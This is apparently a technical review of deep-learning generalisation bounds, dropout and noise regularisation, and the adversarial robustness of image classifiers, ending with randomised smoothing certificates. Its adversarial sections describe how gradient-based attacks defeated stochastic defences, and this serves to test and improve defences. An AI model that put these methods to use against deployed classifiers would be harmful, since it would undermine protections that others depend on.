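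One way out is to give each network its own allowance. Suppose that somebody assigns every possible network $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network then satisfies

$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

A network that compresses to a file of $k$ bits can have weight $2^{-k}$. Memorising 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the last term larger than 1, as it should be. If a network that fits the true labels compresses to 5,800 bits, the last term is about 0.2. Wilson recommends bounds of this kind for very large models because they depend on which networks are likely rather than on how many are possible.

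A LessWrong commenter made the same reply in April 2026 to the post *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, which presents the random-label experiment as the end of the classical approach. The commenter objected that a standard textbook from 2014 already covered PAC-Bayes and other bounds with separate allowances, and that the experiment doesn't refute either. The commenter is right about the logic, but the bounds still need a measure of simplicity that suits trained networks.

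Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that many explanations of deep learning skip this step. Classical theorems show that a simple *class* of models generalises. In newer accounts, simplicity is a property of the *individual* trained model, such as small weights, and no theorem connects that property to generalisation. The bound above doesn't provide this connection by itself, because it holds for any $P$, including one that favours complicated networks.

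Smaller weights don't always mean better generalisation. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a linear model, using the smallest possible weights. Better preprocessing halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but increased the length of the weight vector from 220 to 390. Similarly, proofs that dropout or label noise leads to flatter minima don't establish that those minima generalise better. Dropout's explicit penalty doesn't guarantee small weights either, since Arora and colleagues gave an example with very large weights and a small penalty.

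### A classifier that generalises while uniform convergence fails

After 2016, many researchers tried to tighten the bounds by using properties of the trained weights, such as their distance from their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that these bounds can grow with more training data even as the test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with a batch size of one. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, while two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Quadrupling the data therefore cut the error by almost half but made the bounds more than 2.5 times as large.

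They then constructed a problem in which every bound based on uniform convergence fails. Each input has a signal part and a noise part,

$$x = (2yu,\ \xi), \qquad \|u\|^2 = \frac1n, \qquad \xi \sim N\Big(0, \frac{32}{D}I_D\Big),$$

where $y = \pm1$ is the label and the noise has many more dimensions than there are examples. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step per example to increase $y f(x)$. Its weights end up as $2nu$ on the signal and $\sum_i y_i\xi_i$ on the noise, so

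$$y f(x) = 4 + y\sum_i y_i\,\xi_i\cdot\xi.$$

A positive value means a correct prediction. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 1{,}000{,}000$, the typical values are as follows.

- For a new example, the noise is unrelated to the training noise. The sum is about $\pm1$, so $yf(x)$ is about $4 \pm 1$ and the error rate is around 0.004%.
- For a training example, the sum includes $\|\xi_i\|^2 \approx 32$, so $yf(x)$ is about 36.
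- For a training example with its noise reversed, from $\xi_i$ to $-\xi_i$, the value is about $4 - 32 = -28$.

The classifier thus generalises almost perfectly but misclassifies every example in the mirrored dataset. Nobody would draw that dataset by chance after training, but Gaussian noise is symmetric, so before training it was exactly as likely as the original.

A uniform convergence bound may fail on a set of datasets with total probability $\delta$, but this set must be the same for all classifiers. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, the original dataset and its mirror image both lie outside the set at least half of the time. The classifier trained on the original has a risk near 0 but a loss of 1 on the mirrored data, so the bound must be close to 1. The argument still works when the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all of which have tiny test error.

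Dropout doesn't help in this example. The training objective is linear in the weights, so dropout on the inputs adds no explicit penalty, and the average values remain 4, 36 and $-28$. At $p = 0.5$ it only makes the learned noise weights vary more, which raises the error rate from about 0.004% to 0.3%.

Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same behaviour in a real network with 100,000 hidden ReLU units. The network learned to tell which of two spheres a point lay on, where the spheres had radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points because its decision boundary bulged around every training example.

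### How much of uniform convergence survives?

The best technical reply comes from Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They compare the trained predictor $h$ with a better-behaved stand-in $g$ and split the gap into three parts:

$$L_D(h) - L_S(h) = \big[L_D(h) - L_D(g)\big] + \big[L_D(g) - L_S(g)\big] + \big[L_S(g) - L_S(h)\big].$$

Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle part. In the example above, $g$ could keep the signal weights and set the noise weights to zero. It then classifies everything correctly and belongs to a small class, and a direct calculation shows that the discarded weights do almost no harm on new data. Negrea and colleagues analyse linear regression with more features than examples in this way. They also prove that, in this setting, uniform convergence fails for the trained predictor itself.

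Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated part of this reply. They noted that a bound for the simplified classifier doesn't fully explain why the original generalises, which is true because the first bracket needs a separate argument. But they also conjecture that deep networks learn a simple large-scale boundary with small fluctuations around it. If so, using a simplified stand-in is a natural approach, though it is difficult to find one for a real network.

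Their theorem has two other limits. First, it concerns two-sided bounds, and on the mirrored data the training loss is far above the risk, which is the opposite of overfitting. The argument therefore doesn't cover every bound that only limits how far the risk can exceed the training loss, although they show that it does cover standard PAC-Bayes bounds. Second, they say that uniform convergence might still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, so the result doesn't rule out a useful bound for dropout in settings where its penalty restricts the network.

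*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a follow-up by the same LessWrong writer, is more positive about theories of very wide networks, but still calls the two results "genuinely damning" for the older uniform-convergence and PAC-Bayes approaches. That criticism seems fair for bounds that ignore the labels, but too strong for PAC-Bayes as a whole, which has produced non-vacuous bounds for some real networks.

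### Two upper bounds do not rank two methods

Suppose a theorem proves that the error is at most 30% with dropout and at most 50% without it. The actual errors could still be 10% with dropout and 5% without it.

Ranking the methods also requires a lower bound on the error of training without noise, which is harder to prove than an upper bound. The proof has to track the weights through training and show that they end up at a bad solution, because training might avoid the bad solutions that exist. The theorem also needs assumptions about the data, since noise doesn't always help. In linear regression with one feature, any fixed dropout rate eventually does worse than no dropout as the dataset grows.

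Huang and colleagues prove both bounds for label noise. Each input has two patches. One contains a signal that reveals the label and is the same for every example with that label, and the other contains random noise that differs between examples. When the signal is weak, plain gradient descent memorises the noise faster than it learns the signal. Once the network fits the training labels using the memorised noise, the gradient is nearly zero and the network stops learning.

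Random label flips prevent this. Let $z = yf(x)$, and let $q$ be the probability of a flip. With the logistic loss $\ell(z) = \ln(1+e^{-z})$, the average loss is

$$(1-q)\,\ell(z) + q\,\ell(-z) = \ell(z) + qz.$$

In classification, label noise adds an explicit penalty on confident predictions. At $q = 0.1$ the average loss is lowest at $z = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, whereas without flips it keeps falling as $z$ grows. This limits memorisation while the network keeps learning the signal. Training on softened labels, 90% for one class and 10% for the other, gives the same average loss without randomness. Huang and colleagues point out that the two methods can still follow different paths during training, so their theorem doesn't show whether the penalty alone would be enough.

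Oh and Yun (2024) give a result closer to dropout in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*. Cutout deletes random regions of an image during training, which amounts to dropping inputs in blocks. In their data model, each image has at least eight patches. One contains a feature that reveals the label, one contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak noise. Some features are common, some are rare, and some are extremely rare.

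Plain training learns the common features, but in images with rarer features it memorises the strong noise instead. Cutout sometimes removes the noisy patch and leaves the feature, so the network has to use the feature. When three of eight patches are deleted at random, this happens 27% of the time. Oh and Yun prove that Cutout learns rare features that plain training misses, though not the extremely rare ones. Their version follows the gradient averaged over all possible deletions, so the updates have no noise and the benefit must come from the explicit penalty.

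Both theorems concern two-layer networks on artificial data with far more dimensions than examples, and neither covers dropout of hidden units. Helmbold and Long's separations for linear models compare dropout to a squared penalty rather than to no regulariser. Mori and Mignacco calculate the risk exactly instead of bounding it, so they can compare training with and without dropout on hidden units. The baseline also matters in their results, because the early benefit of dropout disappeared once they tuned the learning rate.

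### Large noise and the kink of the ReLU

A theorem about the thinned networks may not apply to the full network that makes the predictions, though in practice the difference is often small. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) found that the full network was a very accurate substitute for the geometric mean of the thinned ones. It also found that "dropout boosting", a training method with the same masking noise, did only about as well as ordinary gradient descent. A proof therefore has to account for both the masks and how they enter the training objective.

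A more serious problem is that the second-order expansion used for small noise ignores the ReLU's kink at zero, and dropout can easily move a unit's input across zero.

Suppose a ReLU unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$ with $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 2$, and the target is 1. Without noise, the output is 1 and the squared error is 0. Dropout at $p = 0.5$ changes $h_1$ to 6 or 0 and $h_2$ to 4 or 0, so the four equally likely outputs are 2, 6, 0 and 0. Their squared errors are 1, 25, 1 and 1, and the exact penalty is the average, 7. The expansion treats the unit as linear and gives $\frac{p}{1-p}(3^2+2^2) = 13$.

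| Dropout rate | Exact penalty | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.131 |

Lowering the dropout rate $p$ doesn't fix the error, because it makes the deletions rarer but not smaller. However small $p$ is, the sum falls below zero whenever the mask removes $h_1$. Reducing Gaussian noise does help. With multiplicative Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each input, the sum falls below zero 39% of the time at $\sigma = 1$, the noise level that matches $p = 0.5$, but only 0.3% of the time at $\sigma = 0.1$.

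If the two inputs swap values, the noiseless sum is $-1$ and the unit is off. All derivatives are zero there, so the expansion gives a penalty of zero for any target. But at $p = 0.5$ the unit outputs 4 a quarter of the time, so the exact penalty is 4 if the target is 0 and $-4$ if the target is 4.

Widening the layers doesn't necessarily make the noise small relative to a unit's summed input. In an untrained network with random weights of mean zero, positive and negative contributions to that sum largely cancel. At $p = 0.5$, the noise is then about as large as the sum, whatever the width, and a mask switches about a quarter of the units on or off. Wei and colleagues' approximate penalty still recovered most of dropout's benefit in language models, so the expansion can be useful. But a theorem about ordinary dropout would have to bound what the expansion leaves out.

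### Regularisers that act together

Practitioners rarely use dropout alone, which makes it hard to test a theorem about dropout alone. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs, adding dropout and weight decay to data augmentation raised test accuracy by 4.9 points. Without augmentation, weight decay alone added 7.4 points. No run with true labels changed only dropout, so we can't tell from these results how much of the 4.9-point gain came from dropout.

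The effect of noise also depends on the learning rate and batch size. In Damian and colleagues' theorem, the strength of the regularisation from label noise is $\eta\sigma^2/B$, so halving the batch size $B$ has the same effect as doubling the learning rate $\eta$ or the noise variance $\sigma^2$. In Chizat and colleagues' analysis of wide networks, the learning rate helps determine whether dropout's explicit penalty persists. Batch size also affects the generalisation bounds. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, the bounds that grew with the dataset behaved better with larger batches.

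Dropout also interacts with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and variance during training and stores the measured statistics for use in prediction. Dropout in the layer below increases the input's variance, but only during training. With random weights of mean zero and $p = 0.5$, the variance is about twice as large in training as in prediction, so the stored value is too high and the signals in the full network come out about 30% too small. Theorems for networks without normalisation don't cover this effect.

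### What theory can now prove for deep networks without noise

Guarantees for ordinary training have meanwhile improved. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound for fully connected networks of any depth, trained by gradient descent without injected noise. The task is regression with squared loss, and the activation function must be smooth and bounded, like tanh. Up to logarithmic factors, the population risk exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most a constant times

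$$n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+\gamma}}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how smooth the true function is, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how rich a class of functions the network can learn. The theorem requires $2\beta + \gamma > 1$. The rate is minimax-optimal, meaning no method has a faster worst-case rate over all problems that satisfy the same conditions.

The proof shows that a very wide network makes almost the same predictions as a kernel method, which is a linear model on a fixed set of features, so the known rates for kernel methods carry over. For $\beta = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the excess risk falls like $1/\sqrt n$, and each layer needs at least on the order of $d\,n^{5/2}$ units, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the input dimension. With 10,000 examples, that is ten billion times $d$, before multiplying by a constant that grows exponentially with depth. This may be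 more width than necessary, since in a small experiment the predictions already approached those of the kernel method as the width rose from 64 to 512.

Training must also stop after a suitable number of steps, of order $\sqrt n$ in this example. Early stopping then provides the regularisation that noise might otherwise provide. Under these conditions, training achieves the best rate without injected noise, so adding noise can't improve the worst-case rate.

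That leaves open whether noise helps in practice. A rate ignores constant factors, so dropout could halve the excess risk at every sample size without contradicting the theorem. It could also help on particular problems that are easier than the worst case. The theorem covers only networks whose features barely change during training. Zhou and colleagues describe guarantees for networks that learn their features as an important open problem. The separations for label noise and Cutout depend on feature learning, since in both cases the noise changes which features the network learns.

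## Do dropout and random activations protect against adversarial inputs?

Ordinary dropout gives little or no protection against adversarial inputs. Defences that keep the noise on during prediction did well in their inventors' tests, but the best-studied one lost nearly all of its robustness when attackers calculated the gradient differently. Additive noise at prediction time has a proven guarantee, but only for small changes to the input. Noise during training helps more against random corruption, such as blur or static, than against adversarial inputs.

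### Two ways noise could help

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The simplest takes a single step,

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\big),$$

which changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the image within the allowed distance of the original. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change that causes an error. A common limit is $\epsilon = 0.031$ for pixel values between 0 and 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels.

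Training with noise could make the network's function smoother, so that small changes to the input have less effect. Noise during prediction also makes the gradient random, which can mislead an attacker who relies on it. Of the two effects, only smoothing can give lasting protection, because a random gradient does not remove the adversarial inputs, and an attacker may still find them in another way.

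Ordinary dropout is off during prediction, so it adds no randomness that could hinder an attacker. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a dropout rate of 0.3. It classified 95.8% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 3.4% under a Carlini–Wagner attack. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, directly compared networks trained with dropout to one trained without it. The dropout networks were no more robust, whether or not the masks stayed on during prediction. The researchers suspect that dropout training makes all the thinned networks compute similar functions.

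### Defences that keep the noise on

Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random units in a trained network. Unlike dropout, it mostly switches off units with small outputs. It works as follows for a layer with outputs $h_j$.

1. Compute each unit's share of the total activation, $\rho_j = |h_j|/\sum_k|h_k|$.
2. Draw $r$ units with these probabilities, putting each one back before the next draw.
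3. Set every unit that was never drawn to zero, and divide the output of each remaining unit by its probability of being drawn at least once, $q_j = 1-(1-\rho_j)^r$.

With outputs 6, 3 and 1 and $r = 3$, the units are kept with probabilities of 94%, 66% and 27%. Dividing each kept output by its probability of being kept leaves the unit's average output unchanged, as in dropout. On CIFAR-10, pruning reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 89.8% to 83.3%. Under an iterative attack that changed each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels, accuracy was 76.7% with pruning and 31.0% without it. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) also describes a simpler related method, defensive dropout, which leaves ordinary dropout on during prediction, possibly at a different rate from training.

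*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) adds Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer, during both training and prediction. The network classifies an image by averaging its predicted probabilities over several noisy passes. Training minimises the average loss of the noisy networks, which by Jensen's inequality is an upper bound on the loss of their averaged prediction. Adding noise only at prediction time reduced accuracy to about 20% even without an attack. With noise in both phases, a CIFAR-10 network kept 86.1% accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack that reduced an unprotected network to 8.9%. Under a stronger version of the attack, the accuracies were 34.8% and 2.2%.

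Liu and colleagues argue that the noise limits how steep the loss can be, but their derivation shows only that the noise penalises the loss's curvature. A linear function can be very steep and have no curvature. The Jacobian penalty for Gaussian noise gives a better argument for smoothing.

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, learn the amount of noise during training. Each weight $w_i$ becomes $w_i + \alpha\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is Gaussian noise with the same spread as the layer's weights and $\alpha$ is a trainable number for each layer. In ordinary training, $\alpha$ fell below 0.01 in every layer, and accuracy under a PGD attack was 0%. The fall in $\alpha$ is expected if noise raises the training loss, since gradient descent can then lower the loss by shrinking $\alpha$.

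The noise persisted only when combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial inputs as well as ordinary ones. Accuracy under attack then reached 45.9%, compared with about 39% for adversarial training without noise. When Rakin and colleagues left the noise out while generating the adversarial training images, accuracy under attack was 18.1%. One possible reason is that noise weakens the attack used in training, so the network may learn to obstruct that attack as well as resist it.

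### How attackers recovered the gradient

The gradient from a single random mask can easily point the wrong way. Suppose that raising one pixel increases the loss at an average rate of 1, with a standard deviation of 5 across masks. If the rates are roughly normal, one mask gives the correct sign only 58% of the time. The average over 10 masks gives the correct sign 74% of the time, and the average over 100 masks 98% of the time. Averaging works because the average gradient over masks is the gradient of the average loss, as in training.

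In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this and related techniques to re-evaluate nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on gradients that were random, missing or otherwise unusable, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Against stochastic activation pruning, their attack averaged 10 gradients per step, and they reported that accuracy fell to 9% at $\epsilon = 0.015$ and 0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$.

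Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that those two figures came from a faulty copy of the defence. The original method averages its predictions over several passes, but the copy used only one. To keep its accuracy on unaltered images at about 83%, the copy needed twice as many draws per layer, so it pruned much less. Against the correct version, the same attack produced the label the attacker wanted for fewer than half of the images, even after 10,000 steps.

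A different attack then broke the correct version too. Dhillon and Carlini ran the network forwards with random pruning but computed the gradient as if every unit were on. At $\epsilon = 0.031$ this reduced accuracy to 0.1%. So averaging over masks was not enough to break this version, but the pruned network still had almost all the weaknesses of the original.

In the first paper on pruning, adversarial images made for the unpruned network reduced the pruned network's accuracy to 50.8%, whereas attacking the pruned network itself left it at 76.7%. An attacker who knows about the defence can always ignore it, so a well-designed attack should never do worse with that knowledge. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to gradients that were noisy and took a lot of computation. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the 76.7% figure reflected a weak attack.

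### What a sound test requires

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence merely hides its gradients.

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network work better than attacks with access.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fail.
- Random search finds adversarial inputs that gradient attacks miss.
- Larger changes don't make the attack more successful.

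Researchers began to assume that a defence was sound if it showed none of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list doesn't cover every case of hidden gradients, so passing it doesn't prove that a defence is sound. The paper that introduced the list included a similar caveat.

Using too few noise draws can bias a test in either direction. Too few in the gradient weaken the attack and make the defence look better than it is, while too few when checking the result can make it look worse. Suppose the network gives the correct label on 55% of noisy passes, so a majority vote over many passes is correct. With only 10 passes, a majority are wrong 26% of the time, and the attacker would wrongly claim success. *Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that evaluators typically use about 10 to 30 draws,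 and argues that a fair attack targets the defence's average prediction, with enough draws to estimate it accurately.

A sound test should therefore attack the averaged prediction and increase the number of noise draws and attack steps until accuracy stops falling. It should also try gradients from the network without noise, since those broke stochastic activation pruning. Liu and colleagues adapted their attack to the noise, which makes their result more credible than most, but Rakin and colleagues used a PGD attack of only seven steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from its case studies that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it.

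Stronger noise usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that prediction-time noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced one network's accuracy to chance. Training with noise restored its accuracy. Raising the noise to 0.07 then made the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images, and the type of noise made no difference.

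### A guarantee for additive noise

Pinot and colleagues prove that adding noise at prediction time limits the damage from any attack. Their theorem covers additive noise from the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. The proof for the Gaussian case has three steps.

1. Let $\Delta$ be the furthest that an attacker can move the signal at the layer where the noise enters. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noisy signals for the original and altered inputs follow two Gaussian distributions with centres at most $\Delta$ apart. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence is therefore at most $D = \Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$.
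2. The later layers see only the noisy signal, and processing can't increase the divergence. The distributions of the predicted labels therefore also differ by at most $D$.
3. Draw one noisy prediction for each of the two inputs. They agree with probability at least $e^{-D-H(x)}$, where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the predicted label for the original input, a measure of how much it varies with the noise.

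An attack can thus raise the error rate by at most

$$1 - e^{-D}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{-H(x)}\big].$$

The guarantee is useful only for small changes. With pixel values between $-1$ and 1, noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ on the input, and predictions that hardly vary with the noise, an attacker's change with a total length of 0.25 gives $D = 0.125$ and raises the error rate by at most 12 percentage points. At a length of 1, the limit is 86 points. Pinot and colleagues used a PGD attack that could change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.06. The length of that change can reach 3.3, which gives $D \approx 22$ and a limit of 100 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing against this attack. The bound can also be loose for small changes. If the network gives one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the bound allows a rise of 28 points even when the attacker changes nothing.

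The measured accuracies were much higher than the guaranteed ones. Each attack step averaged over 80 noise draws.

| Noise on the input | No attack | Carlini–Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 3.4% | 38.4% |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.01$ | 95.4% | 29.4% | 40.8% |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 82.4% | 52.3% | 58.7% |

At $\sigma = 0.32$, the noisy network did better than adversarial training under PGD, with 56.6% accuracy against 45.6%, and had similar accuracy on unaltered images. But the attacks may have been too weak. An unprotected network kept 38.4% accuracy under PGD, while Rakin and colleagues reduced a different, almost noiseless network to 0% using changes of about the same size. The large benefit from noise of only 0.01 against the Carlini–Wagner attack is also suspicious, because that attack tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can push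 the image back. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that many more noise draws per attack step would weaken their results.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary dropout, which is turned off at prediction time, so the network always gives the same label for the same input. If an attack changes that label, the divergence is infinite and the bound allows any rise in error. Leaving dropout on doesn't fix this. With $p = 0.5$, a unit with output 3 passes on 0 or 6, while an attack that raises its output to 3.1 makes it pass on 0 or 6.2. Whenever the mask keeps the unit, the value it passes on shows which input was used, so the divergence between the signals is again infinite. Stochastic activation pruning has the same problem. Gaussian noise avoids it by spreading both signals over the same range of values.

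### Can a random classifier beat a fixed one?

Dhillon and colleagues give a more general argument for randomness. They treat defence as a zero-sum game between network and attacker, and the best strategy in such games is generally random, as in rock paper scissors. Let $e_m(x)$ be 1 if the network with mask $m$ misclassifies $x$ and 0 otherwise. An attacker who must choose the change $\tau$ without knowing the mask faces

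$$\max_\tau\,\mathbb{E}_m[e_m(x+\tau)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_\tau e_m(x+\tau)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the average error when the attacker knows the mask. Choosing a network at random therefore never gives a higher error under attack than the average of the individual networks' errors, and the error can be much lower. Suppose one change to the input fools network A and another fools network B, but no change fools both. An attacker always succeeds against either network alone, but only half the time against a random choice between them.

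This doesn't show that randomness itself is necessary. Suppose there are two labels, and each network gives the correct one a probability of 40% when it is fooled and 90% when it isn't. Averaging the two outputs gives 65% in both cases, so the averaged network, which is deterministic, can't be fooled by either change. A single network may also be more robust than the average of the group. If an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, a 50% chance of success per attempt becomes 99.9% after ten attempts.

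The argument also holds only if the networks have different weaknesses. Pruned copies of one network apparently don't, since input changes computed from the unpruned network's gradient fooled the pruned version almost every time. Thinned networks under dropout share their weights in the same way, so there is little reason to expect their weaknesses to differ more.

### Random corruption is an easier problem

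Random changes do much less damage than adversarial ones of the same size. In a linear score with 3,072 inputs whose weights all have size $a$, an attacker who changes every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves the score by $3{,}072\,a\epsilon$. If the signs are random instead, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about $\sqrt{3{,}072}\,a\epsilon \approx 55\,a\epsilon$. The attack moves the score about 55 times as far, so a network can handle random noise well and still fail under attack.

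Training with noise does help against random corruption. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) followed every five passes through clean training images with one pass in which every image had added noise. During the noisy passes, they rescaled the gradient to 0.4 times its typical length in the last clean pass. The noise was either Gaussian or impulse noise, which sets random pixel values to 0 or 1. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100, averaged over five seeds. The corrupted test images cover 15 types of damage, such as blur, fog and compression. AugMix is an established method that trains on mixtures of altered images.

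| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 25.7% | 52.6% |
| Interleaved Gaussian noise | 24.9% | 47.5% |
| Interleaved impulse noise | 24.8% | 49.3% |
| AugMix | 25.2% | 36.9% |
| AugMix with Gaussian noise | 24.9% | 35.3% |

With noise-based corruptions left out, Gaussian training still reduced the error from 47.1% to 43.2%, so the improvement on corrupted images doesn't come only from having seen noise before. The 0.8-point gain on clean images is less certain, because it is slightly less than two standard errors of the difference and Wiemann and colleagues chose how often to add noise by its effect on clean accuracy. AugMix helped far more against corruption than noise did.

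The gains on ImageNet were smaller. Fine-tuning a vision transformer with interleaved Gaussian noise lowered the clean error from 20.1% to 19.5% and the corruption error from 69.5% to 66.1%. For a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, impulse noise worked better, lowering the clean error from 25.8% to 25.1% and the corruption error from 89.1% to 87.3%. The main experiments included no adversarial attacks.

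Wiemann and colleagues explain the effect of impulse noise as a penalty on the slope of the loss. But the term they derive is the slope in only one direction, towards a uniform grey image, and it can be negative. Their experiments are better evidence than this derivation. They also show a trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on corrupted ones. When noisy gradients were not rescaled, Gaussian noise lowered the CIFAR-100 corruption error further, to 43.1%, but raised the clean error to 27.6%, worse than with no noise.

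## When does noise at prediction time give a robustness certificate?

Gaussian noise added to the input at prediction time gives a robustness certificate when the final prediction clearly wins a vote over many noisy copies. This method, called randomised smoothing, applies to networks of any depth, whereas most theorems about dropout do not. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same if an attacker's change to the input is below a certain Euclidean length, not that the prediction is correct.

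### The smoothed classifier

Let $f$ be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The definition of $g$ involves noise, but $g$ is deterministic because each input has one most likely class. Its robustness therefore can't come from randomness that hides the gradient, as it did in several defences that attackers later broke.

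### A first certificate from privacy theory

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed their argument from research on databases. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the results. They treat an image as a database and its pixels as the records. With enough noise, any two images $x$ and $x'$ within a chosen distance satisfy

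$$P(A(x)\in S) \le e^{\beta}\,P(A(x')\in S) + \gamma$$

for every set $S$ of possible outputs, where $A$ is the noisy network and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are small numbers. As in Pinot and colleagues' proof, layers after the noise can't weaken the guarantee, so only the part of the network before the noise needs any analysis.

Let $E_A$ be the average score of the top class under noise and $E_B$ that of the runner-up. An attack can lower the first to no less than $(E_A-\gamma)/e^\beta$ and raise the second to no more than $e^\beta E_B+\gamma$. The prediction therefore can't change if

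$$E_A > e^{2\beta}E_B + (1+e^\beta)\,\gamma.$$

This gave the first certificates for a large ImageNet network. About 60% of its predictions were both correct and certified against changes of length up to 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise reduced ordinary accuracy by 8.5 points.

The certified radius was much smaller than it could have been. With two classes, $\sigma = 0.5$ and a top-class probability of 0.9, the best choice of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ certifies a radius of 0.20, while the exact radius is 0.64. Even if every noisy copy received the same label, this argument couldn't certify more than about $0.57\sigma$, because the standard privacy formula for Gaussian noise requires $\beta \le 1$.

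The gap shows up in practice too. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares the two kinds of certificate on CIFAR-10, using the same small network architecture. Both models had an accuracy of about 81%. At a radius of 0.05, the smoothing certificate covered 75.8% of images with correct predictions and the privacy certificate 51.7%. (The privacy model used Laplace noise instead of Gaussian, so the proof may not explain the whole difference.)

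### The exact radius and its proof

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can justify. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the top class under noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every change shorter than

$$R = \frac\sigma2\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

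where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes, $p_B = 1-p_A$ and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a top-class probability of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.13, 0.9 certifies 0.64 and 0.99 certifies 1.16.

The proof for two classes looks for the worst base classifier that is consistent with $p_A$.

1. Fix a change $\delta$. The noisy copies of $x$ follow a Gaussian centred at $x$, and those of the altered input follow the same Gaussian centred at $x+\delta$. The base classifier chooses class A with probability $p_A$ under the first. The question is how small that probability can be under the second.
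2. The worst classifier assigns class A to a region that has probability $p_A$ under the first Gaussian and as little as possible under the second. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests, the way to build this region is to include the points with the lowest ratio of the second density to the first until the total reaches $p_A$.
3. For two Gaussians of equal spread, this ratio at a point $z$ is $\exp\big(\delta\cdot(z-x)/\sigma^2 - \|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)\big)$. It depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$, so the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.
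4. The probability of that region under the second Gaussian is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$. Class A keeps its majority as long as this exceeds 1/2, which means $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

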